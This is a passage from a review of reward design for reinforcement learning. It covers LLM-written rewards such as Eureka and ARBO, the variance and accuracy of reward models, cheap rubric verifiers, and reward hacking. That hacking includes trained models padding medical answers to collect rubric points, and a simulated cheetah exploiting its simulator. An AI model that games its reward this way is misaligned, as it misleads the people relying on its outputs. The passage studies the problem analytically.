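Another approach fits the reward to the learner's current abilities. In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a teacher examines the learner's policy before each round and uses a formula to choose the reward that should help it most. The formula avoids the training run but requires a target policy as input. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) describes a teacher who already has the best policy and its values. This teacher therefore starts with what the training was supposed to produce. The same difficulty arises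 when a designer computes a potential from *V\**. Devidze also develops a version without a teacher, in which the agent designs its own reward as it explores.

### Eureka

In all these searches, people decided what the reward could refer to, and the computer chose the numbers. Ma and colleagues gave both jobs to a language model, GPT-4. Their system, Eureka, gives GPT-4 a written description of a task and the part of the simulator's source code that lists what the program can measure, such as joint angles and positions, with any existing reward code removed. GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions in Python. Some don't run, but at least one of the first 16 did in every environment the researchers tried.

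Eureka trains a separate agent on each working function and scores the agent with F. It also records the value of each term in the reward at intervals during training. It gives the model this record as text, along with the best function so far and some general advice. For example, the model should rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero. It should rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes during training, because the learner can't influence that term. The model then writes 16 revisions of the best function, and the cycle repeats.

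In one printed example, a hand must turn an object to a target orientation. The first draft added the distance between fingertips and object to the reward, which encouraged the hand to stay away. The revision replaced this with a term that grows as the fingers get closer, and added a penalty for spinning the object faster than a set speed. As printed, the penalty is largest just above that speed and fades as the object spins faster. This looks like a mistake, but a search that scores rewards by F can still select a reward that contains one.

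A complete search has five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task and kept the best result, so finding one reward could require training as many as 400 agents. This was feasible because their simulator runs on graphics processors and trains agents up to a thousand times faster than older simulators. Each search took less than a day on eight processors.

Writing 16 drafts and then 16 revisions gave better rewards than writing 32 first drafts. When the model was given only the task score, without the record of each reward term, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

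### What Eureka beat

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. They report that its rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. Both figures depend on how the terms are defined.

The "human reward" is the reward function that came with each benchmark. Researchers who designed the tasks wrote it, and it already contains hints as well as the objective. The "task score" is the benchmark's own measure of success, which for the 20 two-handed tasks is simply 1 or 0. For the other nine it varies: the time a pole stays up, the speed of a running robot, or minus the distance between a drone and its target. To compare tasks, Ma and colleagues use

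$$\frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

where each name stands for the task score of agents trained on that reward, and "Sparse" means the task score itself served as the reward. They limited this ratio to between 0 and 3 for each task before averaging, so that a few huge wins would not dominate.

The 83% appears to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward on all nine single-robot tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. The comparison favoured the human rewards because the training settings had been tuned for them, but it also favoured Eureka, which chose its reward from hundreds of candidates using the same score that decided the comparison. It is unknown how many attempts the human designers made.

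Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka's rewards with the human ones on the nine single-robot tasks. They computed both rewards for every step of a training run and measured the correlation. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones and still did better on the task. The correlation weakened as the tasks got harder, and in a few cases it was negative.

The correlation is with the human rewards, which are themselves hints, and not with the task score, so it doesn't prove that the best reward differs from the objective. Two rewards can also correlate weakly and still have the same best policy, for example when a designer adds a large potential-based term to a rare reward. The result does show that an expert's sense of what to reward at each moment is a poor guide to what will train the agent best. When Ma and colleagues gave Eureka the human reward as its first draft,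 the final reward beat both the human one and the one Eureka found alone on every task they tried. They suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

### Letting the model run the search

Later systems kept Eureka's cycle but changed how the search uses past attempts. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidates in a tree and extends the branches that look most promising, although early candidates often score near zero, which gives the search little guidance. REvolve and EvoNav, which is for robot navigation, keep a population of rewards and derive new ones from the better ones. R★ alternates between changing a reward's structure and tuning its numbers. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) aims to reduce the need for an extensive search by splitting a task into short subtasks, each with a simpler reward.

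Li and colleagues argue that fixed rules for choosing which attempts to build on waste most of the training runs. In the logs of a tree search on seven of the two-handed tasks, they found that 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since most attempts in any search fail to set a record. The lack of reuse is more serious, because a failed reward can reveal what went wrong, and the search never showed the model most of the failures again.

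Their own system, ARBO, leaves most decisions to a language-model agent with a file system. The agent can look up the code, scores, training curves and error messages of every earlier candidate reward. It keeps notes on what may have gone wrong, then writes any number of new candidates. A simple rule outside the agent determines when to refine the best reward and when to start afresh.

Li and colleagues state the reward design problem as Sorg does, except in how they evaluate the agent. Sorg evaluates the agent's whole life, so a worm the bird misses while learning counts against it. Li and colleagues' F measures only the best policy reached during training, so if ARBO's robot drops a block in training, that doesn't count against it.

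They gave each system the same language model and 128 candidates per task. ShinkaEvolve, which evolves programs of any kind, served as a further comparison. These are the average success rates on the ten two-handed tasks:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The success signal itself, no search | 1.4% |
| R★ | 64.0% |
| REvolve | 65.5% |
| RF-Agent | 70.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 74.1% |
| Eureka | 79.2% |
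| ARBO | 91.8% |

ARBO's headline gain of 29.9% is relative to the average of the other five systems, which was 70.7%. Its gain over Eureka, the best of the five, is about 16%, or 13 percentage points. ARBO's average after 64 candidates was higher than any other system's after 128, so it needed roughly half as many training runs.

In a second test, agents had to keep a simulated power grid running for four weeks. ARBO scored 192.8% above the average of the other systems. This percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on where the scale puts zero. Here the scale runs from −100 to 100, and doing nothing scores 0. The number of four-week scenarios completed is more informative. ARBO's agent completed the most, ShinkaEvolve's completed a few and the others completed none. On traffic signals, where every step gives useful feedback, all the systems ended at nearly the same level and ARBO's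 gain was slightly below average.

ARBO saves training runs by using the language model more. It processes about 45 times as much text per candidate as Eureka and generates about six times as much. This is worthwhile as long as training accounts for most of the total cost. ARBO also needs a strong language model, since an older one without step-by-step reasoning produced almost no gain.

The first row of the table is the most relevant to whether reward and objective should differ. With the same learner and the same length of training, rewarding success alone almost never worked, while a searched reward usually did. But the searched reward took 128 training runs to find. Li and colleagues gave the competing searches equal budgets but didn't give the plain objective the same budget as the search, so their experiment doesn't test strong mitigation. The learner rewarded only for success might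 have improved with 128 times as much practice, or with a better method of exploration. Its successes were so rare that more practice alone would probably not have closed the 90-point gap, but the experiment didn't test this.

### The score outside the search

All the systems that write reward code depend on a task score that the search cannot change. ARBO's agent can read its results, but it has no tool that runs the scoring program or edits the records. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) also uses a fixed function to grade each trained routing policy. The gradient methods depend on the objective in the same way, since they adjust the reward to raise the agent's score on that objective.

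A designer who trusts F can use a reward that doesn't resemble the objective, or one with a penalty that looks like a mistake, as long as F ends up high. But a search that trains hundreds of agents and keeps the one with the highest F will favour any behaviour that F overrates.

Some of the scores are crude. One of Ma and colleagues' two-handed tasks is to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the score depends only on whether the spout is close to the bucket, so an agent could succeed without pouring any water. The score for a running humanoid is its speed. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic record with feedback from a person who watched the robot and described in plain language what to improve. The resulting robot ran a little more slowly but more steadily, and a large majority of 20 students who compared videos preferred it to the robot with the best score.

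The score also stops being an independent check if the search relies on it too heavily. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method to language models that solve problems. A model wrote 50 rewards in five rounds, and the search took about 40 hours on one graphics processor. After each round, the system ranked the rewards by their results on the test set and gave the model the ranking for the next round. The final test result therefore partly reflects selection for those questions, and only a test on new questions could show how much of the gain is real.

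Without a score, Eureka can't choose the best of 16 candidates, and Gupta and colleagues' method can't tell a helpful hint from a harmful one. Sorg's guarantee that the best reward does at least as well as the objective has no practical use either, because a designer who can't score the results can't find that reward. A person can judge the results instead, as with the humanoid, but has to watch every candidate. When Ma and colleagues tried this, they cut the number of candidates from 16 per round to one. Lee and colleagues' system has a model judge videos of the robot, which is faster but makes the search only as reliable as that model.

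A language model can write a rubric for training other models to give medical advice or write essays as easily as it writes reward code for a robot. But these tasks have no success signal to show which of two rubrics trains the better model. Developers can measure how often a rubric agrees with human experts on a sample of answers. This is much cheaper than a training run, but it doesn't test the model that learns from the rubric.

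## Whether the most accurate reward is the best teacher for a language model

A developer who can't score the objective usually picks the reward that agrees best with judgements they trust, such as those of human experts. Public leaderboards rank reward models in the same way. This makes sense only if training on a more accurate reward produces a better model. In several recent experiments it often didn't, although some of the least accurate rewards damaged the models trained on them.

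### Accuracy and variance

The usual measure of fidelity is ranking accuracy. Take pairs of outputs *y* and *y′* for the same prompt, and count how often the reward *r* puts them in the same order as the objective *r*_G:

$$\text{acc}(r) = \Pr_{y,\,y'}\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(y)-r(y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r_G(y)-r_G(y'))\big]$$

A reward that orders three pairs out of four correctly has an accuracy of 0.75. The size of the gap between two scores makes no difference to accuracy, but it matters a great deal to a learner. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores of the model's own outputs are:

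$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-\bar r)^2\big]$$

Here π is the model in training and r̄ is its average reward. Suppose a model gives a good answer and a bad answer equally often. A reward that scores them 0.9 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.16, while one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 has a variance of 0.0001. Both rewards are perfectly accurate. Outputs that a model rarely produces have little effect on the variance, so the same reward can have a high variance for one model and almost none for another.

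### Why low variance slows learning

Policy gradient methods learn only from differences between scores, and they give little weight to outputs the model rarely produces. If all the common outputs score about the same, these methods have almost nothing to learn from, even if some rare outputs score very differently, because moving the parameters in any direction barely changes the average reward.

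Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a minimum training time. To raise the average score by a given amount, a model needs at least

$$t \ge C \cdot \text{Var}^{-1/3}$$

where Var is the starting variance, averaged over the training prompts, and C depends on the amount of improvement, the length of the outputs and the network. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for progress on the objective as well as on the training reward. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove this, because the gradient might grow quickly once training began. The proof therefore also shows that low variance keeps the gradient from growing quickly.

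The paper's second theorem compares two rewards for the same starting model. With the first, which is perfectly accurate, improvement on the objective can take arbitrarily long. The second scores one good output well above everything else and ranks the remaining outputs backwards. With 1,000 possible outputs, it could be right about as few as 0.2% of pairs, yet the model improves quickly if it already produces that good output fairly often. The theorem is a strong objection to counting all pairs equally, but a weak argument for tolerating errors about which output is best.

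According to the third theorem, which of two rewards teaches better can depend on the starting model. Each reward favours a different good output. If a model almost never produces the output that one reward favours, it gets nearly the same score from that reward whatever it writes, and learns very slowly. Singh and Sorg similarly found that the best reward for their birds depended on how far ahead the birds could plan.

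The first theorem covers any language model that writes one token at a time. The other two assume a tabular policy, in which every complete output has its own adjustable number, so learning about one output does not directly affect similar ones. All three assume exact gradients, but real training estimates them from a few samples.

### An accurate reward that taught slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges, so that they could measure the objective. They then trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, on seven rewards. Five were reward models they had trained on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixes of comparisons between Pythia's own outputs and comparisons from a public dataset. The sixth was ArmoRM's score divided by a thousand on half the prompts, which doesn't change how it ranks responses to the same prompt.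 The seventh was ArmoRM's unaltered score, which was the objective. They put all seven on a common scale so that none would have an advantage from using larger numbers.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, all comparisons from Pythia | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Reward model, half from Pythia | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
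| Reward model, none from Pythia | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| The objective | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The objective, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The shrunken reward had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111, but it improved the model significantly more slowly than rewards that were accurate on roughly 60% to 66% of Pythia's pairs. For the first couple of epochs (the training program's unit of progress), training with a reward model worked better than training with the objective itself.

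The lead did not last. Models trained on the proxies stopped improving on the objective sooner than the model trained on the objective itself, and some got worse. This happened within the full run of six epochs, which amounted to only three passes over the prompts.

The shrunken reward is an artificial case. Shrinking the scores on half the prompts has nearly the same effect as leaving those prompts out of training, and few developers would do that by accident. The algorithm used here also compares raw scores, whereas GRPO, a common alternative, divides the scores for each prompt by their spread, which should largely undo the shrinking. The comparison with the unaltered objective is more informative, because its variance was lower than that of any of the five reward models even without shrinking.

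After one epoch, improvement on the objective had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's outputs. Those figures come from only six rewards, including the shrunken one, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with improvement. With a smaller model, Pythia-1B, the correlation for variance fell to 0.41. An average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation with improvement, 0.94 for the larger model and 0.89 for the smaller one, which suggests that a reward needs some of both to teach well.

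Their tests of four published reward models support this. The one that scored lowest on a standard benchmark had the highest variance for every starting model. Language models trained with it made the largest gains in its scores, but those gains did not carry over to the objective. Which of the four worked best depended on the starting model, as the third theorem predicts.

Multiplying every reward by a large number raises the variance, but it also multiplies the sampling noise in the gradient. In preliminary experiments, it did not change the pattern.

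### When a wrong score helps

Variance measures how widely scores are spread without regard to which outputs get the high ones. Four of the same researchers took up that question in a follow-up, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They follow each output's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability. In the simplest case, where the outputs have nothing in common, the logit grows at the rate

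$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

An output therefore gains ground if it scores above the model's current average, and it gains faster if the model already produces it often.

Suppose a model gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 20% of the time and a bad answer 79% of the time. The objective scores them 1, 0.8 and −1. The average score is 0.01 + 0.16 − 0.79 = −0.62, so the best answer is 1.62 above average and the mediocre one 1.42 above. The table gives the starting growth rates under the objective and under an altered reward that scores the mediocre answer −1.

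| Answer | Probability | Score under the objective | Logit growth | Altered score | Logit growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 0.016 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.284 | −1 | −0.004 |
| Bad | 0.79 | −1 | −0.300 | −1 | −0.016 |

Under the objective, the mediocre answer's logit grows about 17 times as fast as the best answer's. Following the equation forward, the mediocre answer reaches a probability of 95% while the best answer slips from 1% to about 0.6%. Learning nearly stops at that point, because the average is so close to 0.8 that the best answer has only a small advantage, and the model hardly ever produces it. Under the altered reward, only the best answer scores above average, so the model moves only toward that answer. A rough calculation suggests that the model masters the best answer hundreds of times sooner under the altered reward.

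But the altered reward is worse at first. When the model trained on the objective gives mediocre answers 95% of the time, the model trained on the altered reward still gives the bad answer about three times in four. A designer with a small training budget, or one satisfied with a score of 0.8, should use the objective as the reward.

The starting variance is misleading here. It is 0.54 under the objective and only 0.04 under the altered reward, yet training on the altered reward gives better results in the long run. Shang and colleagues point out that the objective's variance collapses later, once the model gives the mediocre answer nearly every time. High variance at the start predicts fast early progress, but that progress may be toward an answer that is hard to train the model out of.

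They prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The theorem doesn't cover the example above, because it requires bad answers to have a total probability of at most 8% when the mediocre answer scores 0.8. But the researchers saw the same stall in simulations well outside those conditions, where the mediocre answer started at 50%, the best one at 5% to 15%, and bad answers made up the rest.

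The proof also uses a linear policy and assumes that the outputs are unrelated. When the best and mediocre answers share features, making one more likely tends to make the other more likely too. A mathematical proof with one mistake, for example, has much more in common with a correct proof than a polite refusal does. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre answer need not hold the learner back if it resembles the best one. If the two are extremely similar, the learner may even need the reward for the mediocre answer to reach the best one. If they are opposed, the stall is worse than in the earlier example and can be permanent.

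### Errors that hurt and errors that don't matter

Besides beneficial errors like the altered score, Shang and colleagues describe two kinds that are usually harmless. One is a wrong score that is still below the model's average. If a poor answer deserves −1 and gets −0.7 while the average is −0.62, the model will still move away from it. The other is a wrong score for an output that the model almost never produces. But the guarantee for rare outputs weakens very quickly as training gets longer, because those outputs can become more common.

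The best-known harmful reward error is scoring a bad output above the best one, which leads to reward hacking. A less obvious error is giving a middling score to a common but bad output. The model can then stall on that output, as it did on the mediocre answer above, even if the best output still scores highest.

### Partial credit

Programming tasks often come with several tests, and instructions often have several parts. A developer has to decide whether an output that meets half the requirements should earn half the reward. If the objective is complete success, partial credit departs from that objective to help the agent learn.

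Shang and colleagues tried both rewards on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They added the same two instructions to each of 4,000 prompts. An instruction might be to begin the response with a verb. The first reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the response followed. The second gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. Each of the 1,000 training steps used 16 prompts, with 96 attempts at each.

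When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it followed the two about equally often at first, both rewards tended to work well. The researchers report similar results for two other small models.

For the uneven pairs, this experiment favours the view that the reward should match the objective, since the addition meant to help held the learner back. But with the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned both instructions in only about half the runs. In the others, it learned neither, because it didn't produce enough fully correct responses by chance. The short-sighted bird had the same difficulty, since all its actions earned zero.

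Comparing the starting probabilities is not enough either. With some other uneven pairs of instructions, partial credit taught both quickly, while the all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed, mainly when the model almost never followed both together at the start. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which developers trained such a model with partial credit first and later switched to the all-or-nothing reward, which worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward from the start.

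### A better accuracy score

If some errors are harmless, a measure that ignores them should predict training results better. Shang and colleagues tested such a measure, which doesn't count a wrong ranking against the reward when the worse output still scores below the model's average. They trained each of four language models with 13 published reward models, again using ArmoRM in place of human judges.

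The new measure usually predicted improvement on the objective better than ordinary accuracy did. Still, its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some cases. The results for one of the four, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, include some striking mismatches:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Gain on the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.864 | 0.926 | 0.278 |
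| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.850 | 0.930 | 0.374 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.796 | 0.890 | 0.238 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.778 | 0.878 | 0.329 |

A developer who chose by ordinary accuracy would take the first model and lose about a quarter of the available gain. One who used the corrected measure would take the second, which was the best of the 13, but only by 0.004, or two of the 500 test prompts. The Skywork model had the highest score on a public leaderboard but produced the second-smallest gain, while RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest score and produced the second-largest gain.

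The most extreme result came from a reward model named internlm2-1_8b-reward, which had an accuracy of 0.828. Training with it raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's score on the objective by 0.22, but lowered the 1-billion-parameter Llama's score by an average of 1.95 over three runs. The reward model's accuracy was the same in both cases because accuracy doesn't depend on the learner.

A low correlation among these reward models does not mean that accuracy is unimportant in general. For the larger Llama, all 13 had accuracies between 0.778 and 0.864, a range so narrow that other differences between the models can easily hide the effect of accuracy. Seeing that effect requires including much less accurate reward models.

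### Cheap verifiers

Plesner and colleagues did include them. In September 2026, they reported training Qwen3 models of three sizes with rubrics for medical questions, and the largest of the three for legal and financial questions too. They kept the rubrics the same and changed only the verifier that applied them. They screened 52 language models as verifiers and chose 12, from very cheap to fairly expensive. Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, served as the reference for judging both the accuracy of each verifier and the quality of each trained model's answers.

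The measure of agreement was F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It is high when most of the criteria marked as met by the verifier are also marked as met in the reference, and vice versa. The table shows some of the results on medical questions, with the trained models' scores listed by number of parameters.

| Verifier | F1 | 8 billion | 4 billion | 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
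| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | – | – |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference much more often than Grok 4.20 did, but training with it improved the largest model less. That model scored 0.33 before training, 0.37 after training with GPT oss 20B, and 0.46 after training with Grok. Gemma 4 26B did almost as well as Grok and cost about 45 cents per thousand tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, used as carefully as it was for the reference, would cost $133.

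Very weak verifiers did serious harm. LFM2 24B judged individual criteria correctly roughly half the time. With it as the verifier, the largest model hardly improved and the two smaller ones became much worse, with the smallest model's answers shrinking from about 800 tokens to about one. The Qwen3 8B verifier ruined all three learners despite its respectable agreement, and Plesner and colleagues could not explain why.

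F1 predicts so imperfectly partly because it counts individual verdicts, while the learner responds only to differences in total score among its eight attempts at the same prompt. If all eight attempts meet a criterion and the verifier marks all eight as failing, it makes eight errors but leaves those differences unchanged. A single error on one attempt can do more damage, especially if the criterion has a large weight.

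The claim in the title of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* holds best for the largest learner. For the smallest learner, only three of the eleven verifiers tested on medical questions produced a better model than no training, and seven produced a worse one. The researchers also recommended Gemma 4 26B after seeing which verifiers trained the best models. It averaged only about one point below the best verifier across all comparisons for the largest learner, but a developer choosing a verifier in advance would not have had these results.

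The differences between verifiers may also be partly luck, since there were no properly controlled repeat runs. No model was trained with any of the three reference verifiers, so we don't know whether the expensive option would have been better. The references are language models too and may share biases with the verifiers, although two human experts found no errors in 50 of Claude's verdicts. On legal and financial questions, the trained models' answers grew so long that many hit the length limit. All four researchers work for Handshake AI, a commercial company, and one is also at ETH Zurich. These limitations don't show that the result is wrong, but independent replication would be more useful than another comparison by the same team.

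### Does accuracy matter at all?

Some results seem to suggest that a reward's accuracy matters little. Plesner and colleagues describe an earlier study of coding tasks in which random errors in up to 20% of test results lowered a model's score by only about one point. They also mention a report that one mathematics model improved with completely random rewards. That report is poor evidence that the reward can be arbitrary, because later researchers attributed the improvement to a bias in the training algorithm and to test material in the model's original training data.

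The stronger evidence suggests that accuracy does matter, but mainly on the outputs the learner actually produces, and above all in identifying the best of them. The verifier that was right half the time ruined the performance of two of the three models trained with it. Models trained with the published reward model that had high variance and low accuracy scored well on that reward but not on the objective. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models that were accurate on the public dataset but less accurate on Pythia's own outputs were poor for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

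Accuracy matters even more when nobody trains on the reward. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice for this, because picking the top answer depends only on the order of the scores. In Bratman and colleagues' terms, best-of-N uses a reward only for evaluation, while training also uses it for guidance. An accuracy leaderboard can therefore be a reasonable guide to choosing a reward for best-of-N but a poor guide to choosing one for training.

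A developer therefore has to train a model on each candidate reward and compare the results, which is expensive. Short trial runs would cost less, but they can favour the wrong reward. Pythia learned faster from proxies at first and then did better with the objective. In the example with the mediocre answer, training on the objective works much better early on but worse later. In nearly all these experiments, another model replaced the people whose judgement the developer cares about, so even full runs would only identify the reward that leads to the answers that model scores highest.

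## What happens when the learner becomes stronger

A trial run shows how well a reward works for the learner tested. But learners improve through longer training, larger networks or better information, and designers often leave the reward unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether a reward that suited the weaker learner is still safe for the stronger one, even if the task stays the same.

### A reward the bird outgrows

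For the bird that sees the worm only when standing on it, the best reward found gave 0.147 for eating and up to 0.989 for an action it had not taken recently. If that bird could see the worm from anywhere and planned perfectly, but kept the same reward, an action it last took 20 steps ago would earn 0.989 × (1 − 1/20), or about 0.94, which is more than six times the reward for eating a worm. This last figure is a calculation, not an experimental result.

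If the bird flies straight to every worm, it eats once every 6.3 steps on average. It also keeps repeating the same moves, so the term for neglected actions contributes only about 0.93 per step. Worms add 0.02 per step, for a total of 0.95.

The bird could instead tour the grid in a loop of 25 steps, making each of the 16 possible moves once and pecking once at each of the nine squares. It would then repeat each action 25 steps after last taking it, which earns 0.95 per step. The bird also finds two worms per loop on average, which raise the total to 0.96 per step. A perfect planner would therefore choose touring over hunting, and would eat half as many worms as it would by hunting.

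If the bird can also push against walls, it has 20 more actions to keep fresh. A loop of 45 steps then earns a reward of 0.97 per step but yields only 0.044 worms per step. The bird with poor sight ate 0.0745 worms per step with a reward of this kind, so here better sight and planning lead to fewer worms. Another policy may earn even more reward, but it can't be the one that eats the most worms. If only worms were rewarded, the sighted bird would hunt them.

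### Defining reward hacking

Let *J*(π) be the average return of policy π. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a training reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_{\text{reward}}(\pi) < J_{\text{reward}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{objective}}(\pi) > J_{\text{objective}}(\pi')$$

A learner that changes its policy can earn more reward while doing worse on the objective. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which would be worth twice as much to the owner. If the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, this can't happen as long as the robot settles on a fixed set of rooms rather than choosing at random.

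Once the robot can act at random, it can earn more reward while serving its owner less well. Cleaning only the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time earns a reward of only 0.5 but is worth 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all randomized policies are allowed, the reward function and the owner's value function always rank some pair of policies in opposite order, unless one function is constant or both rank every policy identically.

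By this definition, the reward for neglected actions was already hackable when it raised the first bird's catch from 1 worm to 409. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues for a threshold on the objective instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets that threshold with a reference policy. A reward that correlates with the objective under the reference policy is hackable if the reward's best policy scores lower on the objective than the reference policy does.

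How well the touring bird seems to do then depends on what it is compared with. It eats far more than a bird that acts at random, but on the 45-step loop it eats less than its poorly sighted predecessor. Neither comparison shows how many worms it would have caught if the designer had changed the reward.

### Early evidence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model trains on an imperfect reward for a long time. A large reward model stood in for human judges and served as the objective. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained language models on those. The objective score rose at first and later fell, while the training reward kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

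$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. The score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β allows much more training before the decline. Larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that learn from preferences without a reward model.

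Gao and colleagues also compared learners with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and expected the larger one to over-optimize faster. Instead, both learners' objective scores peaked after each had moved almost the same distance from its starting point, with almost the same gap between reward and objective. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only two sizes and a task that both models could already do fairly well.

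Other early results were less smooth. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built faulty rewards by hand for nine settings, and training led to reward hacking in five, according to Skalse and colleagues. In some runs, reward and objective rose together until the objective suddenly collapsed. Skalse and colleagues also describe a simulated cheetah that learned to cartwheel after researchers improved the optimization. It beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. A designer who had seen only weaker cheetahs would have had little reason to expect this.

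### Rubrics under long training

Experiments from 2026 show the same divergence with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, not used in training, checked the results. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly marked as met by the training verifier all three panel members rejected.

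With the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. By the end, the panel considered most of the newly credited answers wrong. With the stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

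Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed almost the same path as the smaller one, which agrees with Gao and colleagues. In these experiments, the danger came from training longer on a flawed reward rather than from using a larger learner. The kinds of mistake also hardly changed. A common one was that the verifier accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, and longer training produced more such answers.

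Problems remained even with better verification. On medical questions, panel members preferred the model trained with the strong verifier to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

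*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, and a language model scored its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the score on detailed criteria of the kind used in training. Appropriateness was the score on separate criteria, written by physicians, about whether an answer gets the main decision right for the patient.

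| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

If the reward is a weighted sum of criteria, a model can miss the decision that matters and make up the points with easy extras. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Scoring the same criteria in all-or-nothing groups, where an extra earns no points unless the rest of the group is also met, recovered about a third of the loss.

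The incentive was visible before training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The model had not yet learned to take advantage of this.

The collapse depended on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing, which the researchers could not explain. Language models did nearly all the judging in both papers. The rubrics were proxies for an objective that nobody could score, whereas the bird's odd reward was a deliberate teaching aid. The papers therefore show how a flawed reward fails as the learner becomes stronger, but not how often a carefully fitted one would fail.

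### When a verifier accepts wrong answers

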